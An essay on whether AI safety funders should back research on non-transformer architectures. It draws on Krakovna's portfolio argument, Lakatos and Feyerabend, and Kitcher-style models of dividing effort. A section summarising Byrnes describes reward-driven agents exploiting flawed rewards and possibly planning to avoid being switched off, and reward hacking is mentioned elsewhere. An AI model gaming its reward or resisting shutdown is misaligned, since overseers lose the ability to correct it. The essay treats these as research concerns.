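# Should AI safety funders back dissenting AI architectures to keep research diverse?

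## What a funder of dissent would be paying for

AI safety is the field that studies how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, especially harm from capable systems that act against the intentions of the people who build or use them. Most of its research now concerns large language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text and then receive further training on tasks. Nearly all of these models use the transformer, a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Developers have improved them mainly by scaling, which means adding data, computing power, parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and training on tasks. Scaling has worked so well that *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer, found little hard evidence that it will stop working soon. This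 success has also led AI research, including safety research, to rely heavily on a single architecture, or basic system design: a system's components, what it learns to predict or do, and how it reasons or plans.

Some researchers expect a different architecture to overtake the language model. Some work on world models, which learn how an environment changes so that a system can predict the results of actions before it takes them. Others work on reinforcement learning from experience, in which an agent learns by trial and error from the rewards an environment returns, with little or no human writing to imitate. A third approach, neurosymbolic AI, combines neural networks with explicit symbols, rules, logic or programs. These approaches overlap. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, wants to combine a world model with trial-and-error learning, and the makers of language models already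 use reinforcement learning to refine what a model has learned from text.

AI safety funders pay for research to reduce the risks of AI. They include charitable foundations, government programmes, individual donors, and AI companies that employ their own safety teams. An investor who backs a rival architecture needs it to make money, whereas a safety funder needs the grant to lower the risk. A rival that fails as a product could still teach researchers something about safety, and one that succeeds could leave the world less safe.

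### Three purchases

A funder of dissent could be paying for a rival architecture, for safety research on a rival architecture that someone else is building, or for unpopular safety research on the dominant systems. A good reason to fund one of these is often not a reason to fund another.

A safety funder would pay to build a rival architecture in the hope that it would be safer or easier to check. Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, call neurosymbolic methods the most promising path to systems that combine pattern recognition with robust reasoning, particularly where explainability and trustworthiness matter. If they are right, a safety funder has grounds to speed up the development of such systems. But the better-known rivals already have rich backers. Transformer reports that LeCun's company, AMI Labs, raised over $1 billion with no plans to earn revenue. In April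 2026 David Silver, who had led reinforcement learning research at Google DeepMind, raised over $1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence. A grant of a few million dollars would make little difference to either company. It would matter more to a neurosymbolic start-up such as Unreasonable Labs, which raised $13.5 million in March.

Money is a smaller problem than the risk that a dissenting architecture turns out to be dangerous. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher who heads Convergent Research, told the same outlet that an AI modelled more closely on the brain "might be pretty dangerous". A language model picks up a rough average of human values from its training text, and developers can adjust that average towards honesty and helpfulness. A system that learns only from its own experience has no such starting point. If Marblestone is right, a safety funder who speeds up the development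 of such systems is paying to make AI safety harder.

The same worry is also an argument for safety research on the rival architecture. Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, describes years of full-time work on alignment (getting a system's aims to match what its designers intended) for reinforcement learning agents that plan with a learned model. Byrnes calls this "a bit of a lonely pursuit" and estimates that more than 90% of artificial general intelligence (AGI) safety researchers focus on language models.

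Byrnes argues that their findings will not carry over because the two kinds of system learn differently. A language model trained on human text directly copies what it observes, so after seeing people write a certain word in a certain context, it produces that word in that context. An agent that watches a person queue for ice cream learns that queuing leads to ice cream, but it acquires no wish to queue, or to be polite about it, unless its rewards already favour such things. Designers can also get the rewards wrong. An agent rewarded for the steps recorded by a user's fitness tracker could do well by attaching the tracker to a paint shaker. Even with a sound reward, the agent can go wrong, because it chooses among plans using its own learned estimate of reward, which may be inaccurate in situations unlike its training. Developers today handle such faults by watching the agent, switching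 it off and trying again. Byrnes expects this to fail once an agent can plan well enough to avoid being switched off.

Funding this work is like buying insurance. It costs little compared with building the rival architecture, and the group doing it is so small that one more researcher is a noticeable addition. But the research will be fully useful only if the rival wins and takes roughly the form the researcher assumed, and Byrnes himself reports gradual progress and no good plan. The case for funding has improved since he wrote, because reinforcement learning has driven much of language models' recent progress in reasoning and coding. Research on reward-driven agents may therefore prove useful even if language models remain dominant.

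A funder of dissent would also be paying for ambitious interpretability research, whichever architecture wins. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what happens inside a neural network, and its ambitious version aims at full understanding. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's team announced that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems of direct use, with progress measured on test tasks, and called on others to follow. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal statement from inside OpenAI's interpretability team, argues for continuing the ambitious work because future systems will probably differ from current ones, and someone who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of knowing when it will stop working.

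That essay gives real but narrow evidence of progress. In 2022 researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain one simple behaviour of a small model. A newer method explains behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but it does so in models that researchers train from scratch to be easy to interpret, and it cannot scale to the largest systems. A commenter on the essay objects that no person can fully understand a network, because it takes in too much of the world's detail to hold in mind, but still wants the agenda kept in "the overall portfolio". The dispute is over whether the work can produce useful results before anyone needs them. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critique of DeepMind's position, warns that if interpretability must compete on immediate results with cheaper methods that ignore a model's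 insides, the projects that survive will be those that delivered such results, whether or not they produced understanding.

### Settling too early

That worry is about premature convergence, in which a community settles on one approach before the alternatives have had a fair test. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) illustrates it with peptic ulcers. An influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria as the cause, and research on the bacterial hypothesis almost disappeared. In the 1980s, a few holdouts showed that the hypothesis was correct.

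Sensible researchers can abandon a better method. Suppose an established method succeeds 50% of the time and a new one 60%, but the new one happens to fail in its first few trials. Researchers who always choose whatever looks better will drop it, and then nobody produces the results that could correct the mistake. Decision theorists describe this as a choice between exploitation (using the option that looks best now) and exploration (testing an option that looks worse in order to learn about it).

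A research field benefits from transient diversity, a variety of approaches that lasts long enough to test them and then gives way to agreement so the field can act on what it has learned. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* (Smaldino and colleagues, 2024) reviews several families of mathematical models and finds the same tradeoff in each. Anything that prolongs the variety leads a group to a better final solution, but more slowly. The exceptions are mainly problems simple enough for trial and error, and teams whose members have conflicting incentives. The models also assume that people can compare solutions directly, agree on which is better and share what they find. AI safety meets these conditions poorly, because companies keep some results to themselves and researchers have no agreed test of whether a safety method will work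 in a system more capable than any that exists.

A field can have diversity of belief without diversity of practice, or the reverse, and a grant mostly buys diversity of practice. A field whose members all think that scaling will probably win could still agree to put a tenth of its effort elsewhere. Conversely, researchers may disagree about the future of AI and still all work on language models, because the jobs, tools and tests are there. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) attributes part of the momentum behind language models to shared tools and benchmarks, and Singer and Garzino Demo point out that a top place on a public leaderboard brings a company investment, staff and customers. A funder can therefore pay someone to test world models without believing that they will win, as long as it thinks that they might and that too few people would otherwise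 test them.

Is AI converging too early? There is good evidence that computer science has narrowed. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) analysed 7.2 million papers from 1990 to 2025 and measured how unevenly the field spreads its attention across keywords. The Gini coefficient, where 0 is perfectly even and 1 is total concentration, stayed flat until 2017 and then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in eight years. AI's share of publications rose from 40% to over 55%, and 54% of authors' 918,862 moves between subfields ended in AI.

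These numbers show that computer science is turning towards AI. They are much weaker evidence that AI has turned towards one architecture, and no evidence that it did so too soon. Lu and colleagues accept that concentration can be efficient, but they worry that a field which converges completely will lose the variety that would produce its next breakthrough. Senior researchers take this concern seriously. A presidential panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence gave the diversity of research approaches its own chapter, one of 17 listed in AIhub's *report on the future of ai research* (2025).

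### Krakovna's portfolio argument

The case for variety within AI safety is almost as old as the transformer. *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* (Krakovna, 2017) argued that research teams should work from different assumptions because nobody knew what design, algorithms or objectives advanced AI would have. Some of the work would turn out useless, but at least one team would be more likely to be right.

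She named four assumptions that teams should vary. The most important for architectures is how closely future AI will resemble current AI. If the two are similar, problems and solutions will carry over to some degree, and researchers should run experiments on current systems. If not, researchers do better to derive safety properties from first principles or work out which alternative designs would be safe.

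Her other assumptions concern method. Teams can work at different levels of abstraction, writing down obvious and stable human preferences, such as breathable air, and using more abstract methods to convey contested ideas, such as fairness. Overlap between the levels is useful because a system might then avoid air pollution both because a rule forbids it and because it is a kind of harm. Teams can also define a safety concept directly or have a system learn it from human feedback. They can assume that the system is unified or that it is made of separately trained modules, some of which check the others. Krakovna thought modular designs were neglected, along with less popular learning algorithms, abstract work on unwanted side effects, and practical experiments on reward hacking, in which an agent exploits flaws in its reward.

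She judged a line of research by whether it helped cover the space of reasonable assumptions. She called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's work somewhat controversial but defended it by that standard, because no other group shared its combination of assumptions. She also asked grantmakers to keep bringing in people from different backgrounds, and mentioned the idea of a lottery among proposals that passed a quality filter.

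The test gives funders a strong reason to back the first team working on a neglected assumption and a weak one to back the fifth. It does not settle how probable an assumption must be to count as reasonable, or what share of a budget it deserves, and funders disagree about both. After nine years of successful scaling, it is also much safer to assume than it was in 2017 that future AI will closely resemble current AI, so hedging against the alternative is less valuable, though still worth something. Krakovna's portfolio consists of safety research, both on rival designs and on unpopular agendas for current ones. To justify paying to build a rival design, a funder needs a further argument about whether that design would be safer.

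### Reasons to concentrate

An old argument for consensus counts against funding dissent. *Transformative research focus considered harmful* recounts how Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, surprised a 1959 conference on divergent thinking by arguing that a field without a firm consensus does not advance at the pace people expect of a science. Shared methods let researchers build on one another's results, and safety researchers who all study language models can check each other's work on systems that hundreds of millions of people use. Timing is another reason to focus on language models. If they reach AGI before any alternative matures, as Transformer thinks increasingly likely, work on the alternatives will not address the systems that pose the danger. And if automated researchers built from language models discover the next architecture, people may not need to find it themselves. Some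 specialists also think that present methods are nearly good enough. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso left a safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work, and David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even with no further progress on alignment. The article disputes that confidence. Such optimism would also weaken the case for mainstream safety grants, whereas the arguments from pace and timing apply only to dissenting ones.

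## Lakatos on when a losing research programme deserves support

In *The methodology of scientific research programmes*, Lakatos (1978) rejected Kuhn's view that a mature science works within one framework at a time. He argued that such monopolies have been rare and short, and that the sooner competition starts, the better for progress. This supports the case for funding dissent. But he also wanted a way to tell a rival worth keeping from one that had run out of ideas, and his advice to funders was harsher than his praise of competition suggests.

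### The parts of a programme

Karl Popper, whose work Lakatos built on, held that scientists should give up a theory when a test contradicts it. Lakatos thought that no theory could survive this rule, because every theory, from the start, faces facts it cannot explain. When Newton published his theory of gravitation, astronomers already knew that it could not properly account for the moon's motion. Lakatos therefore judged whole research programmes, with Newton's as his model case. A research programme is a series of theories that share a set of basic assumptions and a plan for developing them.

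Lakatos called a research programme's basic assumptions its hard core. Newton's hard core was his three laws of motion and the law of gravitation, and his followers agreed not to blame these when a prediction failed. Lakatos called this rule the negative heuristic. If a planet strayed from its calculated path, Newtonians looked for the fault in the protective belt, the adjustable assumptions about such things as how the atmosphere bends light or how many planets there are. They could suppose, for example, that an unknown planet was causing the disturbance, and calculate where it must be.

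The positive heuristic is the plan for improving the protective belt. Newton started with a single point-like planet circling a fixed, point-like sun. His third law ruled this model out because the planet must also pull on the sun, so he let both move around their common centre of gravity. He then added more planets, ignoring the forces between them, and replaced the points with solid balls. According to Lakatos, the mathematics of that step delayed Newton's book by more than a decade. Newton looked hard at the observations only after he had set the balls spinning and let the planets pull on one another. He knew all along that each model was false, and he knew roughly what would replace it.

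With such a plan, scientists know what to do next even when experiments go badly, but they may still make no progress. Lakatos judged a programme's success by its predictions. A programme makes theoretical progress if each new version predicts something that the previous one did not, and empirical progress if some of those predictions come true. He demanded theoretical progress at every step, but confirmation only "every now and then". In one famous case, Edmond Halley used Newton's theory and a short stretch of a comet's path to calculate when it would return. The comet came back after both men had died. Nobody would have expected it to return under Kepler's earlier theory that comets travel in straight lines.

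A programme degenerates when its defenders only explain facts after others have found them. Lakatos gave the example of Niels Bohr's early quantum theory, which had advanced very fast after 1913. Its formula for the light from two-atom molecules contained the term m², where m is a whole number, and measurements refuted it. Bohr's followers replaced m² with m(m + 1), which fitted the data, but the theory gave no reason for the change. As such repairs piled up, a rival programme, wave mechanics, explained them from its own principles and also led to new discoveries.

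At first Lakatos counted a prediction as novel only if nobody already knew the fact. Oddly, this meant that general relativity's explanation of a slow drift in Mercury's orbit didn't count, because astronomers had known about the drift for decades. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), he later accepted an amendment from his co-author Elie Zahar, under which a known fact also counts if no rival predicts it and nobody designed the programme's core to explain it. The amendment helps young programmes, whose supporters have often had time to explain old facts but not to discover new ones.

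### Why the verdict comes late

Lakatos denied that there is any "instant rationality", a way to decide at once, from an experiment or a calculation, which programme should survive. Thomas Young claimed in 1802 that his double-slit experiment had proved that light is a wave. Other physicists agreed only much later, after Augustin Fresnel had developed the wave theory further and its opponents could not keep up. The kinetic theory of heat, which treats heat as the motion of molecules, seemed to trail its rival for decades before overtaking it in 1905 with an explanation of Brownian motion, the jitter of tiny particles in a liquid.

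A young programme therefore needs shelter. Lakatos proposed deciding which ones deserve it by imagining that the established rival did not exist, which removes the rival's head start from the comparison. If the young programme would then count as progress, researchers should not abandon it merely because it has yet to catch up. He said the shelter should last "for a while" but did not specify how long.

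One of Lakatos's cases is Niels Bohr's early support for a theory by Enrico Fermi. In the 1930s some radioactive nuclei seemed to lose more energy than physicists could account for. Wolfgang Pauli suggested that an unseen particle, the neutrino, carried off the rest, and Fermi built a theory on the idea. By 1936 the theory had no striking success, and it conflicted with data from radium E, then the main test substance. Bohr endorsed it anyway, which Lakatos considered premature. Physicists later found that radium E was a very special case, and research along Fermi's lines moved ahead while its rivals made no progress. Despite the theory's poor record, Bohr had a reason to support it, because it extended the new quantum mechanics, which was advancing quickly on other problems. A funder can check whether a small programme with few results also extends a larger one that is advancing quickly.

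Old programmes can recover too. In 1815 William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers. Measurements disagreed, and chlorine came out at about 35.5. Prout's followers kept the hard core, blamed impure samples and overturned one accepted purification method after another, yet some exceptions remained. The chemist Jean Stas gave up in 1860 and declared the theory baseless. William Crookes proposed new theories of separation in the 1880s, but they predicted nothing new. After 1910, Ernest Rutherford's school worked out that two forms of an element can behave identically in every chemical reaction and still differ in weight. Ordinary chlorine is a mixture of atoms weighing about 35 and 37, so its measured weight was an average. The chemist Frederick Soddy compared the old measurements to finding the average weight of a collection of bottles, some full and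 some more or less empty.

Lakatos concluded that there had never been a rational reason to eliminate Prout's programme, but this only weakly supports funding it continuously. Physicists working on a different programme rescued it, and Prout's followers never thought of building powerful centrifuges to separate the elements by weight. Grants to purify chlorine further would have achieved little. A funder in 1886 who wanted to find out whether Prout was right would have done better to fund physics, though nobody at the time had much reason to think so.

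Lakatos also tidied the story by writing in his main text that Prout knew the measurements disagreed with him and explained why, while admitting in a footnote that the real Prout denied any disagreement. In *Beyond footnotes*, Schindler defends Lakatos's general approach to history but attributes his bad reputation among historians largely to this habit of leaving what happened to the footnotes. This matters to funders because Lakatos accepted that even the content of a programme often becomes clear only in hindsight. A funder has to judge the proposal that researchers wrote, which may be much less coherent than the programme historians later describe.

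### Feyerabend's objection

The philosopher Paul Feyerabend, Lakatos's friend and favourite opponent, agreed that scientists should often keep a theory that conflicts with the evidence. He argued that theories can improve and that experimenters make mistakes. Testing a new theory may also require other sciences that are not yet developed enough. To test Copernicus's astronomy properly, researchers needed to understand the atmosphere, the effects of motion and how people see through a telescope, and nobody could expect them to know all this when the theory was first proposed. A failed test may therefore mean only that the theory does not yet fit the rest of science.

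Feyerabend complained that Lakatos's standard gave scientists no guidance. If a degenerating programme can always recover, learning that it is degenerating gives nobody a reason to leave it. He said the standard would have practical force only with a time limit, and was otherwise a verbal ornament. But any limit would be hard to defend, because someone could always ask why researchers should not wait a little longer.

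The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the objection as a dilemma that applies directly to grants. If funders cut off degenerating programmes, they will end some that would have recovered. If they keep funding them, calling a programme degenerating has no effect on whether it gets money.

Lakatos replied that Feyerabend had confused appraising a programme with advising people what to do. A scientist may stay with a degenerating programme even after a rival has overtaken it, but must not deny its poor record. He wrote that "it is perfectly rational to play a risky game" provided that the players do not deceive themselves about the risk. He wanted the scores of rival programmes on public display at all times.

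That is a good answer for a scientist deciding how to spend a career, but it helps a funder much less, because a funder must also divide a budget after appraising the programmes. Honest scores are still useful, because a funder who knows that a proposal is a long shot can compare it with other long shots by how much each would be worth if it succeeded.

### Refusing money

Lakatos did advise funders, immediately after this reply. In the essay "History of Science and Its Rational Reconstructions" he wrote that people who stick to a degenerating programme can do so "mostly only in private". He said journal editors should turn down their papers, and added, "Research foundations, too, should refuse money." This passage contradicts the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which describes him as offering no advice to grant agencies. It is also awkward for anyone who cites him in defence of dissenters,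 because he defended their right to continue but gave them no claim on a funder's money.

But the advice does not apply to every dissenter. An unpopular programme may be young, in which case Lakatos wanted to shelter it, or it may be making successful predictions that most of the field ignores. A popular programme can also degenerate, and then his advice would count against funding it.

Lakatos's reason for the advice is also narrower than the advice itself. He expected such researchers' papers either to solemnly restate their position or to explain away the evidence by changing the wording. A proposal to test a new prediction does neither. Elsewhere in the book he wrote that, to come back, a beaten programme needs a new version that predicts more than the last, and some of what it predicts must be confirmed. A foundation could therefore follow his reasoning by refusing to keep a degenerating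 programme going while funding one well-specified attempt to revive it.

Refusing to fund research does more harm when the research is expensive. A theorist with a teaching job can carry on without a grant, but someone who needs a particle accelerator or a large computing budget cannot continue privately, so a refusal ends the work and with it the chance of recovery that Lakatos insisted on. Refusing to fund cheap research does less harm, but it also saves less money.

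A foundation would also have to identify degenerating programmes correctly, and an early attempt to do this went badly even though Lakatos actively helped. In 1974 Peter Urbach applied Lakatos's method to rival explanations of differences between groups in IQ scores. He judged that the programme based on environment was degenerating compared with the one based on heredity. In 1987 James Flynn reported that children scored far higher than their parents and grandparents, which heredity could not explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Urbach's paper "something of an 'own goal'" for the method. A foundation that acted on the paper would have stopped funding the environmental programme thirteen years before it recovered. This is one case, so it cannot show how often such judgements fail.

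Lakatos expected such decisions to be disputed, and said in a footnote that they require common sense as well as rules and must be open to appeal. In practice, a researcher can appeal a funder's refusal only if there is another funder to apply to, preferably one that uses different reviewers.

### Programmes that nobody can test yet

Lakatos's two verdicts, progressive and degenerating, are hard to apply when researchers have no new results to judge. Branahl (2024), in *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes*, proposes a third verdict, stagnant, for a programme whose theorists remain productive but whose ideas nobody can test because of circumstances outside their control. Without new results, nobody can tell whether the programme is getting better or worse, so Branahl treats stagnation as neutral and warns against abandoning such a programme too soon. A programme with plenty of data but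 no theory that fits it is not stagnant, because its researchers can always revise or discard the theory.

This proposal is useful to funders because it draws attention to the obstacle. If an instrument or a dataset would make a test possible, buying it may achieve more than paying for further theory. But the proposal does not answer Feyerabend, since a programme could remain stagnant indefinitely. Supporters of a failing programme also have an incentive to blame circumstances. Branahl believes a sharp definition prevents this abuse, but someone still has to decide whether the obstacle lies outside the programme.

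String theory is a hard case. Physicists developed it around 1970 to explain the strong force, which holds atomic nuclei together. Most of them dropped it when quantum field theory made better progress on that problem. A few continued and found that the theory was a candidate for a quantum theory of gravity, which physicists badly wanted. It then grew to dominate fundamental physics. Yet Johansson and Matsubara (2009) report in *String Theory and General Methodology* that decades of work by a large number of physicists had produced no new testable prediction.

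String theory may also contain a repair of the kind Lakatos condemned. It requires ten dimensions, but people observe only four, so many string theorists suppose the other six are curled up too small to notice. Johansson and Matsubara suspect that the number six was chosen to fit what people observe, but they cannot rule out a future test. Theorists later found that the theory allows an immense number of solutions, and many gave up hope of deriving our universe's properties from it.

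The few researchers who kept working on string theory in the 1970s won over their field, but without the confirmed predictions that Lakatos required. A funder who had backed them would have picked the future majority and still not known, decades later, whether the theory was true. Influence is therefore a poor measure of whether a grant for dissent has succeeded. The case also gives funders a reason to track whether the leading programme passes new tests, because a field can go on growing for a long time without doing so.

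### A checklist for funders

Lakatos was writing about theories of nature, whereas an AI architecture is a design and a safety agenda is a set of methods. Their supporters might instead predict what a system of a given size will be able to do, or which hidden faults a method will find in a model. With that change, a funder can ask four questions about a dissenting programme and its leading rival, whether the rival is a theory of physics or the scaling of language models.

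1. What did its researchers predict in advance? Count dated statements that could have turned out false and that supporters of the rival did not also make. A result that was already known counts if nobody designed the approach to produce it.
2. Which of those predictions came true? Record the failures as well, and compare the total with the money and people involved. A programme with a thousand times the budget should have more successes to report.
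3. What did the researchers change after a failure? A good repair leads to a new prediction that someone can check. A bad one, like the switch from m² to m(m + 1), only fits the result that caused the trouble.
4. What will they do next, and why? They should be able to name the next experiments, explain how these follow from their basic assumptions, and say which results would count against them. If they cannot yet run a test, they should say what prevents it and what removing the obstacle would cost.

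A young programme with a clear plan can still deserve a grant before any of its predictions are confirmed, while an old one with a long series of bad repairs should get, at most, enough money for one decisive test. Lakatos set no time limit, so the funder has to choose one and write it into the grant, along with the results that would justify renewal. Any date will be somewhat arbitrary. Smaldino and colleagues found that longer-lasting variety leads to better solutions but takes longer to produce them, which suggests setting the date by how soon the field needs an answer. For AI safety, that depends on how long researchers have before systems become dangerous.

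## Mathematical models of dividing effort between rival approaches

Lakatos's criteria can help a funder choose which dissenting programmes to support, but not how much to spend on them. Some philosophers of science have used methods from economics to study that question. They treat researchers as a limited resource and ask how to divide them between rival approaches to give the whole community its best chance of success.

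*The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) begins with a fable about the chemists of 1787, who had to choose between phlogiston theory and Lavoisier's new chemistry. Suppose the evidence favours phlogiston by 0.51 to 0.49 one morning, and an experiment at noon reverses the figures. If every chemist follows the evidence, they all work on phlogiston in the morning and all switch to the new chemistry once the news has spread. Each chemist has acted sensibly, but a ruler in charge of chemistry would never have assigned them all to one theory when the evidence was so close.

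Kitcher thought separating what chemists believe from what they work on did not fully solve this problem. A chemist who only wants to reach the truth personally has no reason to work on the less likely theory. Chemists have a reason to do so only when they consider what everyone else is doing.

### Kitcher's two methods

In Kitcher's main model, chemists want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography or build toy models by guesswork, and everyone agrees that crystallography is more promising. Each method has a success function, which gives its chance of finding the answer when n people work on it. The simplest one Kitcher used is

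p(1 − e^(−kn))

Here p is the chance that the method would succeed with unlimited workers, and k measures how much difference each worker makes. The first few workers help most and later ones add less and less. Kitcher assumed that the methods share the same k and that at most one of them can succeed, so the community's chance is the sum of the two functions. With N workers in total, that chance is highest when the number using the better method is

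n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

Some people should use the worse method whenever ln p₁ − ln p₂ is less than kN, where p₁ and p₂ measure how promising the better and worse methods are, k measures how much difference each worker makes, and N is the number of workers. This condition is easier to meet when there are many workers, when each makes a large difference, or when the methods are about equally promising. A small field with a hard problem, where each worker makes little difference, should put everyone on the better method unless the two are almost equally promising.

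If each chemist chooses the method more likely to work, they will all choose crystallography, and they will never find the structure if only the toy models could have worked. Kitcher compared them with selfish chemists who want a prize that goes to a randomly chosen user of the successful method. These chemists avoid crowded methods, which give each of them a smaller chance of winning. When k is large, they divide themselves roughly in proportion to the methods' chances of success, which is close to the best split if those chances are nearly equal.

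Kitcher also considered methods that achieve little until enough people join. Selfish chemists can then get stuck on the favoured method, because one person who switches adds too little to the alternative to gain anything. Kitcher's remedy was a laboratory director who moves the whole group to the alternative. A grant large enough to pay for a team would have the same effect.

He extended the argument to choosing between theories, where the community can either commit to the likelier one now or divide its effort until the evidence settles the matter. In a simplified case, division is better if

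p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁

The left side is p, the chance that a true theory overcomes its current problems, times the value of settling the question later. The right side is the more likely theory's probability minus the other's, times the value of backing the true theory from the start. If the theories' probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2 and p is 0.9, the condition holds only if settling the question later is worth at least two-thirds as much as backing the true theory from the start. Short timelines make the condition harder to meet.

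### Rewarding only the first discoverer

Scientists usually give credit for a discovery only to whoever made it first, even if another team does equally good work and finishes a week later. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), the philosopher Michael Strevens defended this priority rule as a way to spread scientists sensibly across research programmes. Society gains a great deal from the first discovery and, he assumed, nothing from the second, so rewarding the second would attract too many people to programmes that are likely to lose the race.

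*Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* (Rubin and Schneider, 2021) illustrates the argument with two research programmes. The strong one succeeds with probability n/(n + 10) when n scientists work on it, and the weak one succeeds with probability m/(m + 50) when m scientists do. Both can succeed, but the second success adds nothing. With 100 scientists, the best split is 70 in the strong programme and 30 in the weak one.

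Suppose instead that scientists earn credit for how much they raise their own programme's chance of success, whether or not it finishes first. With these functions, only 39 would join the strong programme, because it needs few people to do well and later arrivals add little. Under the priority rule, only the winning programme earns credit. When both programmes succeed, the strong one may be as likely to win as the other, in which case it attracts 43 scientists, or it may always win, in which case it attracts 82. The priority rule therefore moves scientists towards the strong programme, as it should, but the number who join may be below or above 70.

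The real reward system is also far from the winner-take-all one Strevens defended. Stein (2021) studied races between teams to publish the same discovery and found that the losers were only 2.5% less likely to publish and received 20% fewer citations.

Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, attacked the assumption that a second discovery is worthless. If the first result is wrong, society benefits when a second team checks it, but the priority rule gives that team little reason to do so. Romero cites a project that repeated published psychology experiments and reproduced about 39% of the findings, and scientists at the biotechnology company Amgen who could reproduce only 11% of 53 landmark cancer papers. The objection matters for AI safety because developers may rely on a method whose failure would be dangerous. A second team working on the same architecture is then worth more than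 these models imply, which is one argument for concentrating effort.

Credit can also go to the wrong people. In Rubin and Schneider's simulation, when two scientists make the same discovery, the better-connected one often gets the credit because news spreads through a network of colleagues. New scientists choose programmes partly by where people like them have been getting credit. Even when the simulated community started at the ideal 70–30 split, it quickly moved away from it.

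Heesen, in *The credit incentive to be a maverick*, doubts that credit can produce a good mixture of cautious and risk-taking scientists. In his model, scientists choose projects by weighing impact, speed and the chance of success, and the credit they can expect does not depend on what others do. A shortage of risk-takers therefore gives nobody a reason to become one. In *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013), Strevens himself later looked for ways the priority rule could fail.

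### Knowing what everyone else is doing

Kitcher and Strevens assumed that scientists know every programme's success function and how many people work on it. In *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor* (2011), Muldoon and Weisberg tested both assumptions by simulating 500 scientists who chose between an easy project and a hard one. The projects were equally promising, but the hard one needed more people to succeed, so most scientists should have worked on it.

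The first variation of the model limited how many colleagues each simulated scientist could see. With full information, the scientists divided themselves well between the easy and hard projects. When their range of vision fell to about half of what they needed to see everyone, most chose the easy project, and below about 30%, nobody worked on the hard one. Scientists who couldn't see how crowded the easy project was overestimated how much they would add to it.

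In a second test, the scientists could see what everybody was working on but disagreed about how difficult the projects were. Although their estimates were right on average, between 1% and 7% of the scientists ended up on the wrong project, and nearly 12% did when the projects differed more in difficulty. With 500 scientists, too many always joined the easy project, but with 50, too many joined the hard one. Muldoon and Weisberg expect the priority rule to make such errors worse in large communities, perhaps leaving nobody on the project less likely to succeed.

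Their results do not show how badly any real field divides its effort, but they do suggest that a funder could usefully find out how many people work on each approach, publish the figures and direct its own money to the gaps. The funder would still have to guess the success functions. Muldoon and Weisberg argue that the probabilities in these models can only be bets, because some approaches, such as phlogiston chemistry, never had any real chance of being right.

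### Two architectures and 100 units of money

A funder willing to make such bets can use Kitcher's algebra to set a budget. Suppose it has 100 units of money for safety research on two architectures. Developers will build exactly one of them, and research on the other will be wasted. The funder estimates a probability of 0.8 that they will build the favourite and 0.2 that they will build the minority approach. If it spends *a* units on the favourite, the chance of producing an adequate safety method for that architecture is 1 − e^(−*a*/30), and the same function applies to *b* units spent on the minority approach. On either architecture, the first 30 units buy a 63% chance of success, the next 30 add 23 percentage points and the next 30 add 9.

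The 30 and the credences are illustrative. No measurement of safety research supports them, and a different 30 would change the answers considerably.

The funder wants to maximise

0.8(1 − e^(−a/30)) + 0.2(1 − e^(−b/30)), where a + b = 100

1. At the best split, one more unit does equal good on either side, so 0.8e^(−a/30) = 0.2e^(−b/30).
2. Dividing and taking logarithms gives (a − b)/30 = ln 4 = 1.386, so a − b = 41.6.
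3. Since a + b = 100, a is 70.8 and b is 29.2, or about 71 and 29.
4. The chance of success is 0.8 × (1 − 0.0944) + 0.2 × (1 − 0.3778) = 0.849. With everything on the favourite it is 0.8 × (1 − 0.0357) = 0.771.

Hedging raises the chance of success from about 0.77 to 0.85. The hundredth unit spent on the favourite adds about a tenth of a percentage point, while the first unit spent on the minority approach adds about seven times as much. The advantage of hedging shrinks quickly as the funder becomes more confident in the favourite.

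| Credence in the favourite | Units for the favourite | Units for the minority approach | Chance of success, best split | Chance of success, all on the favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 56 | 44 | 0.815 | 0.579 |
| 0.80 | 71 | 29 | 0.849 | 0.771 |
| 0.90 | 83 | 17 | 0.887 | 0.868 |
| 0.95 | 94 | 6 | 0.918 | 0.916 |
| 0.97 | 100 | 0 | 0.935 | 0.935 |

At a credence of 0.95 in the favourite, a − b is 30 × ln 19 = 88.3, which leaves about 6 units for the minority approach. Giving those units to the favourite instead would lower the chance of success by less than a fifth of a percentage point. The minority share reaches zero at a credence q of about 0.966, where 30 × ln(q/(1 − q)) = 100. Much of the disagreement about funding dissent may therefore depend on whether the favourite's chance is nearer 80% or 95%. A funder who finds the two figures equally plausible should use their average,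 0.875, and give the minority approach about 21 units.

A range of splits does almost as well as the best one. At 0.8 and 0.2, giving the minority approach 20 to 40 units comes within one percentage point of the best result, and the first 10 units provide more than half of the benefit.

The difficulty of the research matters more. If it takes 60 units instead of 30 to reach a 63% chance of success, the minority share falls from 29 to 8, and above about 72 units it is zero. In this model, harder research favours concentrating funding, because the favourite still needs the money, although people who consider safety research very hard sometimes cite its difficulty as a reason to try many approaches.

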